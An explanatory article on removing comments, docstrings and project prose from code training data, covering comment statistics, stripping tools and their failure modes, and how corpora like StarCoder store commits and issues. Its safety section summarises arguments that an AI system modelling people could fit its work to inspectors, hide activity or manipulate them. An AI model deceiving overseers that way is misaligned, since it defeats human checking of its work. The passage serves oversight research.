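# Stripping comments and docstrings from code training data

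## Text inside code and the reasons to remove it

Language models that write software learn from very large collections of source code, much of it from public projects on GitHub. Programmers write code for one another as well as for computers, so these collections contain a lot of ordinary human language, such as explanations, warnings, apologies, people's names, and messages to users. Some engineers delete part of this language before training a model because they regard it as noise. Some AI safety researchers have proposed AI systems with extensive technical knowledge but little knowledge of people, and code without its human language seems like plausible training data for such systems.

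### Where the language sits

A short Python function, of the sort a billing program might contain, has most of the kinds in it:

```python
def days_overdue(invoice, today):
    """Return how many days late the customer is."""
    # Ana in billing wants weekends counted too
    late = (today - invoice.due).days
    if late > 30:
        log.warning("Customer has ignored two reminders")
    return max(late, 0)
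```

The line that starts with a hash mark is a comment, text for human readers that the Python interpreter ignores. The sentence in triple quotation marks is a docstring, a string that comes first in a module, class or function and documents it. Unlike a comment, a docstring stays available to the running program, which can read it and print it as help. The warning about reminders is a string literal, text between quotation marks that the program uses as data, here by writing it to a log. Names such as `days_overdue` and `invoice` are identifiers. The programmer chose them, and the computer would accept other spellings.

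Stripping deletes the comments and docstrings and leaves the rest of the code unchanged. In this example, it would remove the mentions of Ana and her department but leave those of a customer, an invoice, a due date and two ignored reminders. Language of this sort that remains in a code corpus after stripping is the corpus's residual text.

Besides explaining code, programmers use comments for license notices, reminders to themselves and credits. For *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments with phrases like "by ChatGPT" and found 19,816 files containing AI-written code. The same search would not find these files if their comments had been stripped.

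Software projects also contain prose outside their source files. A README file introduces a project to newcomers, and programmers attach a commit message to each saved change. GitHub also hosts issues, where users report faults, and pull requests, where programmers propose and discuss changes. Some training collections deliberately include this kind of text. One is The Stack, a collection of openly licensed code from BigCode, an open scientific collaboration. Its second version has about 900 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), that version adds pull requests, issues and notebooks to the source files.

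Some code also contains personal details. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) scanned the first version of The Stack for email addresses, IP addresses and secret keys for *SantaCoder*, BigCode's report on a small code model. About 8% of 15.1 million Python files and 6% of Java files contained at least one. They left detecting people's names for later work.

### How much of it there is

The best measurements come from the training data of StarCoder, a larger BigCode model. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) describes that data as 305 million files in 86 programming languages, totaling over 800 gigabytes and selected from public GitHub projects of 2015 to 2022. *Code Needs Comments* (Song, Guo and colleagues, 2024) computed comment density for ten of these languages, meaning the share of characters, excluding spaces, tabs and line breaks, that belong to comments.

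| Language | Non-white characters (billions) | Comment density |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 44.1 | 21.9% |
| Java | 66.8 | 19.2% |
| Ruby | 5.2 | 18.2% |
| C# | 30.8 | 17.6% |
| C++ | 38.0 | 17.5% |
| Rust | 6.4 | 16.4% |
| Go | 19.6 | 15.5% |
| JavaScript | 46.9 | 13.5% |
| PHP | 42.3 | 12.1% |
| TypeScript | 20.1 | 12.1% |

The average is 16.7%, or about one character in six. An older count by Arafat and Riehle, cited in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024), was similar, at 18.67% across 5,229 open-source projects, though the two counts may use different units.

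Comments are very unevenly spread. Ben Allal and colleagues found none in about 20% of Python and Java files and in 45% of JavaScript files, while Song and colleagues point to a well-kept project with a comment density above 40%. Song and colleagues take the averages as evidence of a shortage, and trained models on code with comments added rather than removed.

All these figures describe code written before AI assistants were in wide use, and they may now be low. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 79% of the developers who used an AI assistant added comments to the program they were changing, compared with 54% of those who didn't. These percentages count developers rather than characters, so they suggest that comment density is higher with AI assistants but can't be used to calculate a new figure.

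### Terms for training and scoring

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The final version of SantaCoder was pretrained on 236 billion tokens of Python, Java and JavaScript. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Song and colleagues fine-tuned an existing code model on a set that included 4,394 examples of code with added comments, so that it would learn to write comments. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest fixed, to measure that component's effect. Ben Allal and colleagues trained the same model with and without training on filling gaps in the middle of a file, and compared the scores.

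Three scores recur. The first, pass@k, is the share of programming problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. Researchers usually estimate it by generating a larger number n of programs for each problem and counting the c that pass. The chance that a random draw of k includes at least one success is then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 20 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 for that problem is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. So a pass@100 figure and a pass@1 figure for the same model can be far apart, and nobody should compare one with the other.

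Exact match is the share of outputs identical to the reference answer. When SantaCoder filled in single lines hidden from working Python functions, 44% of its lines were identical to the originals. BLEU measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference text. If the reference is "returns the largest value" and the model writes "returns the largest number", the output shares three of its four words and two of its three word pairs, and BLEU combines such fractions into one number. Both scores are lower when a correct answer uses different words from the reference. Ben Allal and colleagues note that textual similarity correlates only weakly with whether generated code is correct, so pass@k matters more when the code can be run.

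### Engineering reasons for removal

The oldest reason for removing comments is to limit vocabulary size. Early neural models of code gave each distinct word its own entry in a fixed list, and programmers constantly coin new words. *Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning* (2019) reports a corpus with more than 11.5 million distinct words. Getting below 100,000 would have required replacing every word that occurred fewer than 200 to 300 times with an "unknown" marker. Removing comments seemed an easy way to shrink the vocabulary. *CodeGRU* (2019), which is typical of the period, removes blank lines and all comments before counting the vocabulary, and replaces literal values with the names of their types.

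Even then, removing comments reduced the vocabulary only slightly. In the 2019 corpus, masking the comments (replacing each with a fixed placeholder) cut the vocabulary by 5%, and masking the strings cut it by a further 11%. *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) reports a 6% reduction for comments. Most of the unusual words were in the code itself. The same paper warns that filtering is destructive and "needs to be thoroughly justified". Newer models avoid the vocabulary problem because their tokenizers build rare words from common fragments. SantaCoder's vocabulary, for example, has 49,152 entries.

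A better reason to remove comments is that they make code longer. Masking them cut the size of the 2020 corpus by a further 26% after whitespace had been removed. When Song and colleagues deleted the comments from StarCoder's Python files, the total fell by about a fifth, from 20.8 billion tokens to 16.7 billion. This makes training cheaper for anyone who pays by the token. Length also matters when a user gives a trained model a long program to read. *Inside Out* (2025) cites a test of long-input code understanding by Liu and colleagues in which most models did better without the comments, though Google's Gemini models did not.

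Another complaint is that comments are often wrong because programmers change the code and forget to update them. *Are your comments outdated?* (2024) examined 83,916 changes to code with comments attached and found that programmers also changed the comment in only 8% to 9% of cases. The other comments are not necessarily false, since many code changes don't affect a comment's accuracy. But earlier work on three Java projects found that 97% of comment changes were made in the same revision as the code change, which suggests that a comment not updated with its code is seldom updated later.

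It is less clear how much harm wrong comments do. *Inside Out* cites work by Macke and Doyle, who had models write tests for code and found that incorrect comments substantially degraded the results, while missing comments mattered little. In *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), one model received comments that another had written while solving the same problem, and comments describing a wrong solution left pass@1 essentially unchanged. However, these were harder problems that the comment-writing model had failed, so there may have been little performance to lose. Both experiments tested comments in a model's input, so their results may not apply to training data, where a wrong comment sits among billions of tokens.

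Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment, and leave it there. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, looked for commented-out code in 6,403 popular Python projects and found it in 84.62% of the projects and 13.09% of the files, though it made up only 4.53% of comment lines. Where they could restore the code and scan it, about a fifth of the lines had detectable defects. They then placed defective commented-out code near the point where an AI assistant was to continue a program, in 1,000 samples and at eleven positions for each. The assistants (GitHub Copilot and Cursor) produced more defective code than without it, and an explicit instruction to ignore the commented-out code reduced the defects by 21.84% at most. These results are a good reason to delete commented-out code, but they give little support for deleting the other 95% of comment lines.

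### The safety reason

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for caution about AI systems that model people, for reasons unrelated to noise. A human model is whatever in an AI system represents how people think and behave or what they want. They asked researchers to put more effort into advanced systems that work without one.

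Kumar and Garrabrant mainly argue that a system's work is harder to check when the system can model people. Suppose an advanced system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before it is built. If the system has a model of transit but not of people, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it also has an accurate model of the inspectors, it may have found a design that suits them but not the city, and they can't tell the difference because the design was fitted to their judgment. Kumar and Garrabrant liken this to the difference between a student who studies the material and one who studies past tests. They admit that some of the problem remains without human models, since engineers who keep rejecting flawed designs and rebuilding the system will slowly select for flaws they can't see, but they think this pressure is much weaker.

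The other main argument is that a bug can make a system that represents human preferences in detail go wrong in exactly the way people mind most. A faulty system with no information about those preferences will do damage that has no particular relation to them. The first kind of failure happened on a small scale in 2019, when OpenAI was training a language model on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to produce fluent text of the kind raters were told to rate lowest. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a good psychological model of people makes it much easier to hide activity from them or manipulate them.

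Evan Hubinger described one way to act on this, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which look inside a model, to make sure that it thought about nothing else. The hope is that such a model would be far less able to trick people. One difficulty Hubinger saw is that a model that stays within its subject could still build another model that does not. Another is that a system whose safety depends on not thinking about people cannot help align AI with them, so it might speed up technology without making the next system any safer.

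Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, disagreed with Garrabrant, first in writing and then in a public conversation in 2021. He objected that keeping a system ignorant of people would make it less useful, because picking out the behavior people want from everything a system might do takes a great deal of information about them. He also objected that it would limit oversight. People can supervise a system by its results alone, or they can also judge the steps it took, which Shah thought could add a lot of safety. But a system that learns from such feedback will also learn about the people who give it, so developers who insist on keeping it ignorant of people have to give up much of their best means of supervising it. Shah was also uneasy about very capable systems, since one pursuing more resources would have a reason to study people on its own and could do it quickly.

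Garrabrant granted that it is dangerous to let a system find its own way of reasoning, which may be alien and hard to follow. He answered that the danger from systems that model people is different in kind and that far fewer people were working on it. He thought inspectors might one day be able to tell a system that is reasoning about physics from one that is reasoning about people, but he had little hope that they could tell a system that models people to help them from one that does so to manipulate them. If a system isn't supposed to model people at all, inspectors only have to make the first, easier distinction. Much of his disagreement with Shah comes down to how well anyone will be able to see inside these systems, and Shah was more hopeful. Shah accepted that manipulation is harder to spot in a system that models people, but still would not have put resources into avoiding human models.

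Applying these arguments to comments in source code is an inference, since none of them was about comments. If a model learns about people from text by and about them, a code corpus with less of that text should teach it less. Kumar and Garrabrant say that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Stripped code lies somewhere between the two, and their standard for such cases is demanding. To the extent that human modeling is a bad idea, they write, "it is best to not do it at all". Garrabrant's easier distinction also depends on human modeling being entirely absent. If a model had formed a partial, indirect picture of people from invoices and log messages, inspectors would still have something to find, perhaps in a form that is harder to recognize.

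Whether stripping comments and docstrings is worth doing then depends on how much it reduces a model's ability to write, complete, repair, summarize, search and translate code. It also depends on whether the strings, identifiers and surrounding prose still contain so much language about people that the model learns about them anyway.

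## How comments and docstrings are removed

A program that strips a source file first detects the file's language, then splits the text into tokens or parses it into a syntax tree. It marks the comments, finds the docstrings by their position, deletes both, repairs the layout, and parses the result again as a check. Tokens here are the smallest units of a programming language, such as a name, a bracket or a whole string, not the word fragments that language models read. A syntax tree also records how the tokens fit together, for example which statements belong to which function.

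### One function, before and after

This function emails a customer about an overdue payment:

```python
def send_reminder(customer, invoice):
    """Email a customer whose payment is overdue."""
    if not customer.email:
        raise ValueError("This customer never gave us an email address")
    subject = "Overdue: invoice #" + invoice.number
    body = ("Dear " + customer.name + ", your payment is two weeks late. "
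            "If money is tight, please call us and we will work it out.")
    send_email(customer.email, subject, body)  # be kind, most people just forget
    log.info("Reminded a customer who has not paid")
```

Correct stripping leaves this:

```python
def send_reminder(customer, invoice):
    if not customer.email:
        raise ValueError("This customer never gave us an email address")
    subject = "Overdue: invoice #" + invoice.number
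    body = ("Dear " + customer.name + ", your payment is two weeks late. "
            "If money is tight, please call us and we will work it out.")
    send_email(customer.email, subject, body)
    log.info("Reminded a customer who has not paid")
```

Not counting spaces and line breaks, stripping removed 70 of the function's 408 characters (42 in the docstring and 28 in the comment), or about 17%. The remark saying that most people just forget is gone. The error message, the subject line, the log entry and both sentences of the email remain, including the offer to work something out if money is tight. These strings have 160 characters between their quotation marks, nearly half of what is left. An invented function with this many strings doesn't represent the average file, but it is a useful test for the tools.

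### Finding the comments

The program needs to know the language first because the same characters mean different things in different languages. Two slashes start a comment in Java and divide whole numbers in Python. *Nirjas* (Bhardwaj, Sahil and colleagues, 2024) describes a comment extractor that looks up the file's extension in a table and applies that language's comment rules. Extensions can be ambiguous. MATLAB and Objective-C both use `.m`, and `%`, which starts a comment in MATLAB, is common inside Objective-C strings. The language version matters too. *Static Prediction of Runtime Errors by Learning to Execute Programs* (2022) reports having to discard 76,888 programs from a large Python collection because they were in Python 2.

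The simplest way to find comments is with a regular expression, a pattern that matches text character by character. For Python, the pattern `#.*` matches a hash mark and everything after it on the line. In the reminder function, it removes the comment but also cuts the subject line down to `subject = "Overdue: invoice `. That string has no closing quotation mark, so Python can't parse the file. Bhardwaj and colleagues discuss this problem using the string `"#this is not a comment"`. Their pattern skips a hash mark that comes directly after a quotation mark, which works for their example but not for the subject line, where other words come between the quotation mark and the hash mark.

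A better pattern matches strings as well as comments, so that comment markers inside strings are ignored. A function that Microsoft released under an open license does this for most languages. Its pattern matches line comments, block comments, single-quoted strings and double-quoted strings. The search runs from left to right and doesn't search matched text again. In `"https://example.com"`, the double-quoted string matches first, so the two slashes inside it don't start a comment. The function then replaces each comment with a space and leaves the strings unchanged.

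The pattern still doesn't cover strings in backticks, which JavaScript and Go allow, so a web address in backticks loses everything after `https:`, including the closing backtick. It also misses PHP comments that start with a hash mark. The function returns Ruby files unchanged, so all Ruby comments remain in a mixed corpus.

A lexer, the part of a compiler or interpreter that splits text into tokens, avoids most of these mistakes because it follows the language's own rules about where strings begin and end. It would return `"Overdue: invoice #"` as one string token and the remark about forgetting as one comment token, and the stripper would only have to drop the comment tokens. Python comes with a lexer called tokenize, and Pygments, a library for coloring code on a screen, has lexers for hundreds of languages. When Ben Allal and colleagues measured comments for SantaCoder, they used Pygments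 for Java and JavaScript, and tokenize together with a parser for Python. But lexers need well-formed code. According to the Python documentation's *tokenize* page, the module's behavior on invalid code is undefined, and it raises an error if a docstring never ends.

Python's own parser, in the ast module, discards ordinary comments when it builds the syntax tree, so it can't be used to find them. Tree-sitter, an open-source parsing tool with grammars for many languages, keeps comments in the tree and records where each one starts and ends. *Data hound* (Buzatu, 2025) used it to locate the comments, strings and identifiers in 3.35 million Java files, to label each character with its human language. A stripping tool can use the same positions to delete the comments without changing any other character. Tree-sitter also returns a tree for a file with syntax errors and marks the parts it couldn't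 parse, whereas Python's parser stops with an error.

### Finding the docstrings

Comments have their own markers, but a docstring differs from other strings only in its position. A program can easily find docstrings in a syntax tree by checking whether the first statement of each module, class and function is only a string. The Python documentation's *ast* page lists a helper, `get_docstring`, that accepts only module, class and function nodes.

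Deleting every string in triple quotation marks also removes long strings that the program needs, such as the text of an email, and misses docstrings written in ordinary quotation marks. cloc, a tool that counts lines of code, counts docstrings as comments. According to its manual, this is "not always correct" because the same kind of string can be part of an assignment or a function call.

Programs that work from tokens identify docstrings by the neighboring tokens, which can cause errors. In Python files, Microsoft's function deletes a string if it comes right after an indentation or the end of a statement, or if it starts at the left margin. The code is nearly identical to a function that Dan McDougall posted on Stack Overflow in reply to Uniyal's 2009 question, *script to remove python comments docstrings*. Uniyal had asked for a script that could handle awkward cases, such as an indented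 block that starts with `'string' >> m`. The string there is part of a larger expression, but Microsoft's function deletes it and leaves `>> m`, which isn't valid Python.

That error is at least easy to detect. This one is not:

```python
notice = (
"Your payment is late"
)
```

The string starts at the left margin, so the function deletes it and leaves an empty pair of parentheses, which Python accepts as an empty tuple. The file still parses, and nothing goes wrong until the program tries to use the notice.

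Other token-based strippers have different gaps. *nudatus.py* counts open square brackets and braces so that it doesn't mistake a list item for a docstring. It doesn't count open parentheses, and the reminder email continues onto its second line inside parentheses. A script by Willmer (2017) treats any string outside an expression as a docstring but, according to a note in the code, doesn't yet recognize indented ones. Function docstrings are normally indented, so the script would leave most of them in.

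Some programmers write a bare string in the middle of a function as a makeshift comment. It isn't a docstring, because it isn't the function's first statement, so a tool that removes only comments and docstrings leaves it in. The transform described in python_minifier's *Remove Literal Statements* removes any statement that consists only of a literal value, including these strings.

Removing docstrings can change what a program does, even if the tool identifies every docstring correctly, because some programs read their own docstrings through the `__doc__` attribute. python_minifier therefore keeps the module docstring if the module mentions `__doc__`. The bug report *__doc__ attribute references disabling all removal of literals* describes two problems. A single mention of `__doc__` anywhere in the file stopped the tool from removing any docstrings, and code that accessed a docstring in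 another way failed because the docstring had been removed. The reporter called the second case very contrived.

Docstrings can also contain tests. Python's doctest module searches them for examples written like an interactive session, runs each example, and compares the result with the one written below it. Deleting such a docstring also deletes its tests, so the next test run reports no failures from them. One commenter on Uniyal's question objected to removing docstrings for this reason. However, Python's own `-OO` option compiles a program without its docstrings, so programmers have some reason not to depend on them. mnfy, another tool for shrinking Python programs, uses that option as its standard for a safe change.

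The most common difficulty is probably the function or class that contains nothing but a docstring:

```python
class CardDeclined(Exception):
    """The bank refused the customer's card."""
```

Python requires every function or class body to contain at least one statement, so deleting a docstring that is the only statement causes a syntax error. mnfy replaces the docstring with `pass`, a statement that does nothing, and python_minifier replaces it with a zero. Both keep the code valid, but they add statements to the training data that no programmer wrote.

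### Deleting the text and repairing the layout

If a comment takes up a whole line, deleting it leaves a blank line, so pyminifier's *minification.py* also deletes the line break. Deleting too much can join neighboring words. In C, deleting the comment from `int/* days late */n` would produce `intn`, so Microsoft's function leaves a space. A user of McDougall's code complained that it had turned `import Anything` into `importAnything`. Some programs need to keep line numbers the same so that error reports still refer to the right place. *parser pre process* does this by putting line breaks where the comments were.

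Stripping also depends on line breaks, because a comment that starts with two slashes ends at the end of its line. In *Removing comments from original source*, fasterinnerlooper, a user of a code dataset, found that the dataset's files had been joined into single long lines, so it was no longer clear where a comment stopped and the code began.

Microsoft's function finishes by deleting every blank line in the file, including blank lines inside the strings it has kept. The code still runs, but its output can change. For example, an email template with three paragraphs becomes one block of text.

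Another method is to parse a Python file and print the tree back out as code. The comments disappear because the tree never contained them. *Exploring Code Style Transfer with Neural Networks* (2022) reports 700,000 training examples made this way to teach a model to add comments, and describes the output as the same code with only the comments removed. The printed code does the same thing as the original but often looks different. The Python documentation warns that the two may not match, and printing can change quotation marks, spacing and line breaks. The model would therefore have had to learn to restore the original formatting along with the comments. In an ablation that compares a model trained on original code with one trained on reprinted code, researchers can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the comments or the formatting.

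Parsing the result again catches broken strings and empty function bodies, but not the lost payment notice or the merged paragraphs. A stronger check compares the original file's syntax tree, minus its docstrings, with the stripped file's tree. The two should be identical apart from line numbers and any filler. Comments aren't in the tree, so this check can't detect any that the stripper missed. Running a lexer over the output and counting the remaining comments is a useful additional check.

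### Comments that do work

A computer generally ignores comments, but programmers use some of them to give instructions to the operating system, the compiler or another tool.

| Comment | What reads it | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| `#!/usr/bin/env python3` | The operating system, to choose an interpreter | The script may not start when a user runs it directly |
| `# -*- coding: latin-1 -*-` | Python, to decode the file | Python may misread accented letters or reject the file |
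| `# type: List[str]` | Type checkers | The checker no longer knows the intended type |
| `# noqa` or `// eslint-disable-line` | Linters, which look for likely mistakes and bad style | Warnings that the programmer had turned off come back |
| `// @ts-ignore` | The TypeScript compiler | An error that the programmer had silenced comes back |
| `//go:build linux` | The Go build tools | Go may try to build the file on other systems too |
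| `/* istanbul ignore next */` | A tool that measures how much code the tests run | The measured share changes |
| `// SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT` | Lawyers and license scanners | Readers can't see the license terms in the file |

In Go, a comment directly above the line `import "C"` can contain C code, which the Go tools compile into the program.

Strippers differ in which comments they keep. Willmer's script keeps any comment on the first two lines, because interpreter lines and encoding declarations have to be there, so it would also keep ordinary prose on those lines, such as an author's name. pyminifier keeps only the interpreter line and the encoding declaration. The command-line tool uncomment has a list of directives to keep for each language, but in version 2.2.2 the Python list also includes any comment that starts with `NOTE:`, which is usually ordinary prose. By default, uncomment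 3.5.1 also keeps documentation and TODO comments, which are reminders about unfinished work. These defaults suit a developer tidying a project, but someone who wants to keep human language out of a corpus would have to change them.

A model trained without any Go build tags is unlikely to write one when a program needs it. Removing directives does no immediate damage in the training corpus, because nobody needs to run the files there. License notices record who owns the code and on what terms others may use it, so a pipeline can copy them into a separate record before deleting them.

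### Errors in both directions

A stripper can delete too much or too little, and preventing one error often causes the other. Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained classifiers to recognize AI-written code and stripped comments from a random tenth of their training examples so that the classifiers would rely less on comments. They removed a hash comment only if it took up the whole line. In the reminder function, this rule would keep the `#` in the subject line, but also the remark about people who forget. Deleting too much is usually the worse error for an engineer who wants working code, while deleting too little is usually worse for a safety researcher who wants less language about people.

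Nested comments can cause a removal pattern to leave comment text behind and break the code. In C and Java, a block comment ends at the first `*/`, but Rust, Swift and Haskell allow one block comment inside another. If a Rust file contains `/* old wording /* too harsh */ ask Ana */`, Microsoft's pattern stops at the first `*/` and leaves `ask Ana */` in the file, which causes a syntax error.

Files that mix languages are even harder to strip. A web page can contain HTML, JavaScript and CSS, each with its own comment syntax. A Python string can contain a database query with a comment, such as `-- skip customers who have died`. Python treats the comment as part of the string, so even a perfect Python stripper will keep it. Jupyter notebooks store code as strings in a JSON file. Standard JSON has no comments, so a stripper that treats a notebook as plain JSON removes nothing.

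There is little direct evidence about how often stripping tools make mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite earlier studies reporting 100% precision and recall for comment extraction with regular expressions, which would mean that everything extracted was a comment and no comment was missed. They report no such test of their own tool, and they describe many cases in which it mistook code for comments. The makers of uncomment advertise it as "100% accurate" without publishing a measurement. Tree-sitter makes that claim more believable for comment markers inside strings, but it doesn't solve the problem of comments inside embedded code.

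Some files are invalid to begin with. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), Fujii, Tajima and colleagues tried to compile about 41 million Python files from the second version of The Stack, and 9.7% failed under Python 3.10. The share that a parser can't read may be slightly lower, because some code, such as a `return` statement outside a function, parses but doesn't compile.

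Files with syntax errors may matter more than all the subtler problems. The function documented in NVIDIA's *utils.text_utils* for extracting comments and docstrings, for example, fails on them. If a pipeline keeps these files unstripped, and they contain as many comments as other files do, nearly a tenth of all Python comments will stay in the corpus. If it drops them, it loses some code, though perhaps none worth keeping. When Fujii and colleagues removed files that didn't compile, the model they trained did better on programming problems.

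## Commit messages, README files and other project prose

Even a perfect comment stripper misses much of what programmers write, because it only looks inside source files. Suppose the billing program from the earlier examples has sent payment reminders to someone who has died. The project's other prose might record the episode like this:

| Kind of prose | Invented example | Where a training set keeps it |
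|---|---|---|
| Issue | "My father died in March and you have sent him two reminders. Please stop." | A collection of conversations |
| Pull request | "Skips customers marked as deceased. Ana wants to check each case by hand, but there are only two of us." | The same collection, or a record that also holds the code change |
| Commit message | "Skip deceased customers when sending reminders" | A text field next to the old and new code |
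| README | "The billing team runs this program. We plan to add text messages next year." | A Markdown file |
| Notebook text | "Most people pay within a week of the first reminder." | A text cell between cells of code |

Most README files are written in Markdown, a simple format for text with headings and links. A notebook is a document that mixes text, code and the code's output.

Most of this prose contains more about people than comments do, because its writers are asking other people for something or arguing with them. The issue mentions a bereavement and makes a request, and in the pull request people disagree about who has time for what. Commit messages are usually drier. *Brevity is the Soul of Wit* (Kuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives "Add varargs RequestParams convenience constructor" as a real example, and reports that the names of methods, classes and variables frequently appear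 in such messages. It also notes that developers short of time often neglect to write good commit messages.

Project prose is also much easier to remove than comments. Leaving out every file ending in `.md`, or not downloading issues, doesn't require a lexer or a syntax tree, and removing a commit message means emptying one field. The main risk is overlooking a place where prose has been copied. For instance, commits can include changes to README files. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 57.7 million single-file commits for *OctoPack*, and 7.6 million of them changed a Markdown file, more than for any programming language. Emptying the message fields would leave all of that text in place. Leaving out whole documents also has a drawback, because it removes the examples of working code in README files and the error messages in issues.

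### How StarCoder stored it

StarCoder's training data is the best-documented older example. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) counted Markdown as a programming language. It made up 9.8% of the training mix, more than Python and second only to Java. Conversations from issues and pull requests made up another 7.1%, commits 4.2% and notebooks 1.7%.

Markdown and the conversations came to 129 gigabytes. The comment densities that Song and colleagues measured imply about 53 billion non-whitespace characters of comments in ten of StarCoder's languages. The comparison is rough because the units differ and people paste a lot of code and logs into issues. Still, stripping only the comments from this corpus could easily have left in more prose than it removed.

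Li and colleagues stored each conversation as one document, with the title first and a marker between replies. They deleted issues with very short messages, cut the middle out of very long replies, and removed replies from bots. They treated the number of participants as a sign of quality, so they generally kept conversations between two or more people and kept those with a single participant only if they were fairly short.

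To protect privacy, they replaced the participants' usernames with numbered labels, placed before every reply so that a model could still tell the speakers apart. Usernames of people who were mentioned but took no part were left in. They replaced real names with placeholders, using a detection model that found 97% of the names in a test. To avoid false alarms, they ignored any name without a space, so "Ana" on its own would have stayed in the text.

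This is a reasonable way to protect Ana's colleagues, but it does very little to further the safety aim of keeping knowledge about people out of a model. A conversation with numbered speakers still shows how one person complains, how another gets defensive, and how the dispute is settled. Li and colleagues selected for conversations between several people, which is roughly the opposite of what follows from Kumar and Garrabrant's argument.

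Each commit in StarCoder's training data had three parts in a fixed order: the old code, the message and the new code. A commit often changes one or two lines of a long file, and a model learns little from copying the rest, so the data included the full file only 20% of the time. Otherwise it included up to 32 lines on either side of the change. The data left out commits with an empty subject line or a message that looked automatic.

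The training data included notebooks in two forms. One version converted each notebook to an ordinary script, turning the text cells into comments that a comment stripper would remove. The other kept text, code and output as separate fields with markers between them. A comment stripper run on the code fields would not remove the text, so a pipeline also has to drop the text fields.

### A pull-request corpus from 2026

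Newer corpora tend to combine the pieces that StarCoder kept separate. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, started from 16.4 million pull requests. About 38% changed no important source file, 25% appeared to come from bots, and 24.5% were never merged (many fell into more than one group). After further filtering and sampling, they trained on 2.0 million pull requests in twelve languages, totaling 17.7 billion tokens. They excluded pull requests that changed only documentation.

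Programmers often describe a pull request with little more than "Fixes #123", where the number refers to an issue. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked up each linked issue and added its title and description. They stored the code change as pairs, each with a passage to find in the old file and its replacement. The passage to find had to be long enough to occur only once in the file. They applied every change to the old code and discarded the example unless the result matched the new code exactly.

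The average description in this corpus has only 60 words, next to more than a thousand lines of code. But the complaint about the dead father is in the same document as the code that fixed it, whereas in StarCoder's data they would be in separate documents. A model can therefore learn from this corpus what programmers do when a person asks for something. That is very useful for a coding assistant, and it also teaches the model about what people want.

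Other recent projects keep more of the discussion, or add to it. One of the two formats in *daVinci-Dev* (2026) has replies and code reviews in the order people wrote them. For the other, a language model adds a summary of the pull request and improves the commit messages, to imitate a programmer planning and reasoning before each edit. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a pull-request pipeline with a step that synthesizes "developer thoughts". *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists commit messages and task descriptions among the annotations added to raw code. A developer who wants a corpus without project prose would have to leave out these synthetic versions as well as the originals.

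Some of the original prose is now synthetic too. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps) write commits, summarize their own pull requests, and sometimes reply when a developer asks for changes. This text presumably contains less about the people on a project than the project's older discussions do, although an agent replying to a dissatisfied reviewer still has to address what that person wants.

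### Commits as instructions

A commit message like "Skip deceased customers when sending reminders" reads like an instruction, and the accompanying code change carries it out. Muennighoff and colleagues turned such pairs into training data for following instructions. At the time, most instruction data for code came from OpenAI's models, whose terms forbade using their output to build competing models.

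They collected almost 4 terabytes of commits from 2016 or earlier and filtered them down to about 2 gigabytes. A message had to have more than four words and start with a capitalized verb from a fixed list, such as "Add" or "Fix". They removed messages that contained "I" or "I'm", sign-offs, and messages thanking someone. The filter was meant to produce clean instructions, but it also removed much of what the messages said about their authors. After filtering, the average message had 10 words, compared with 59 words of old code and 78 of new code, so about 7% of the words were prose.

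They then fine-tuned StarCoder on 5,000 of these commits together with 8,587 chat dialogues, few of which contained code. The tests used 164 small Python problems in three ways. For repair, the model got a function with a planted bug and had to fix it. For explanation, it had to describe a function and then rewrite it from its own description. For writing, it got a description and had to produce the function. The scores are pass@1:

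| Fine-tuning data | Repair | Explanation | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| Chat dialogues | 23.1% | 34.5% | 46.4% |
| Chat dialogues and code benchmark data | 28.4% | 28.4% | 45.0% |
| Chat dialogues and commits | 30.4% | 35.1% | 46.2% |

Adding commits to the dialogues improved repair by 7.3 points, or about twelve functions, and made almost no difference to the other two tasks. Data from existing code benchmarks gave most of that gain in repair but made explanation worse. The commits included pairs of old and new code as well as messages, so the messages may have contributed nothing to the gain.

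StarCoder had seen commits in pretraining. When Muennighoff and colleagues presented the repair problems in StarCoder's own commit layout, the model fixed 32.7% of the Python functions without any fine-tuning, compared with 8.7% when they used an ordinary instruction. It had evidently learned from pretraining that the code after a commit message is a changed version of the code before it. It is less clear how much it had learned from the wording of the messages, because the markers in the commit layout alone indicate that a change is coming.

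Commits were a poor substitute for ordinary code files, however. A small model with SantaCoder's architecture, pretrained only on commits, fixed 3.2% of the Python functions, while SantaCoder fixed 6.5% after the same number of tokens. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the commit model had to learn six programming languages and SantaCoder had to learn only three.

### Training coding agents

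By 2025, developers were using commits and pull requests on a much larger scale to prepare models for work as agents. The usual test was SWE-bench, in which a model gets a real issue and the project's code and must write a change that fixes the problem. Its "Verified" version has 500 issues that people have checked. The model has to work out from a user's complaint what the user wants, so the task requires some understanding of people.

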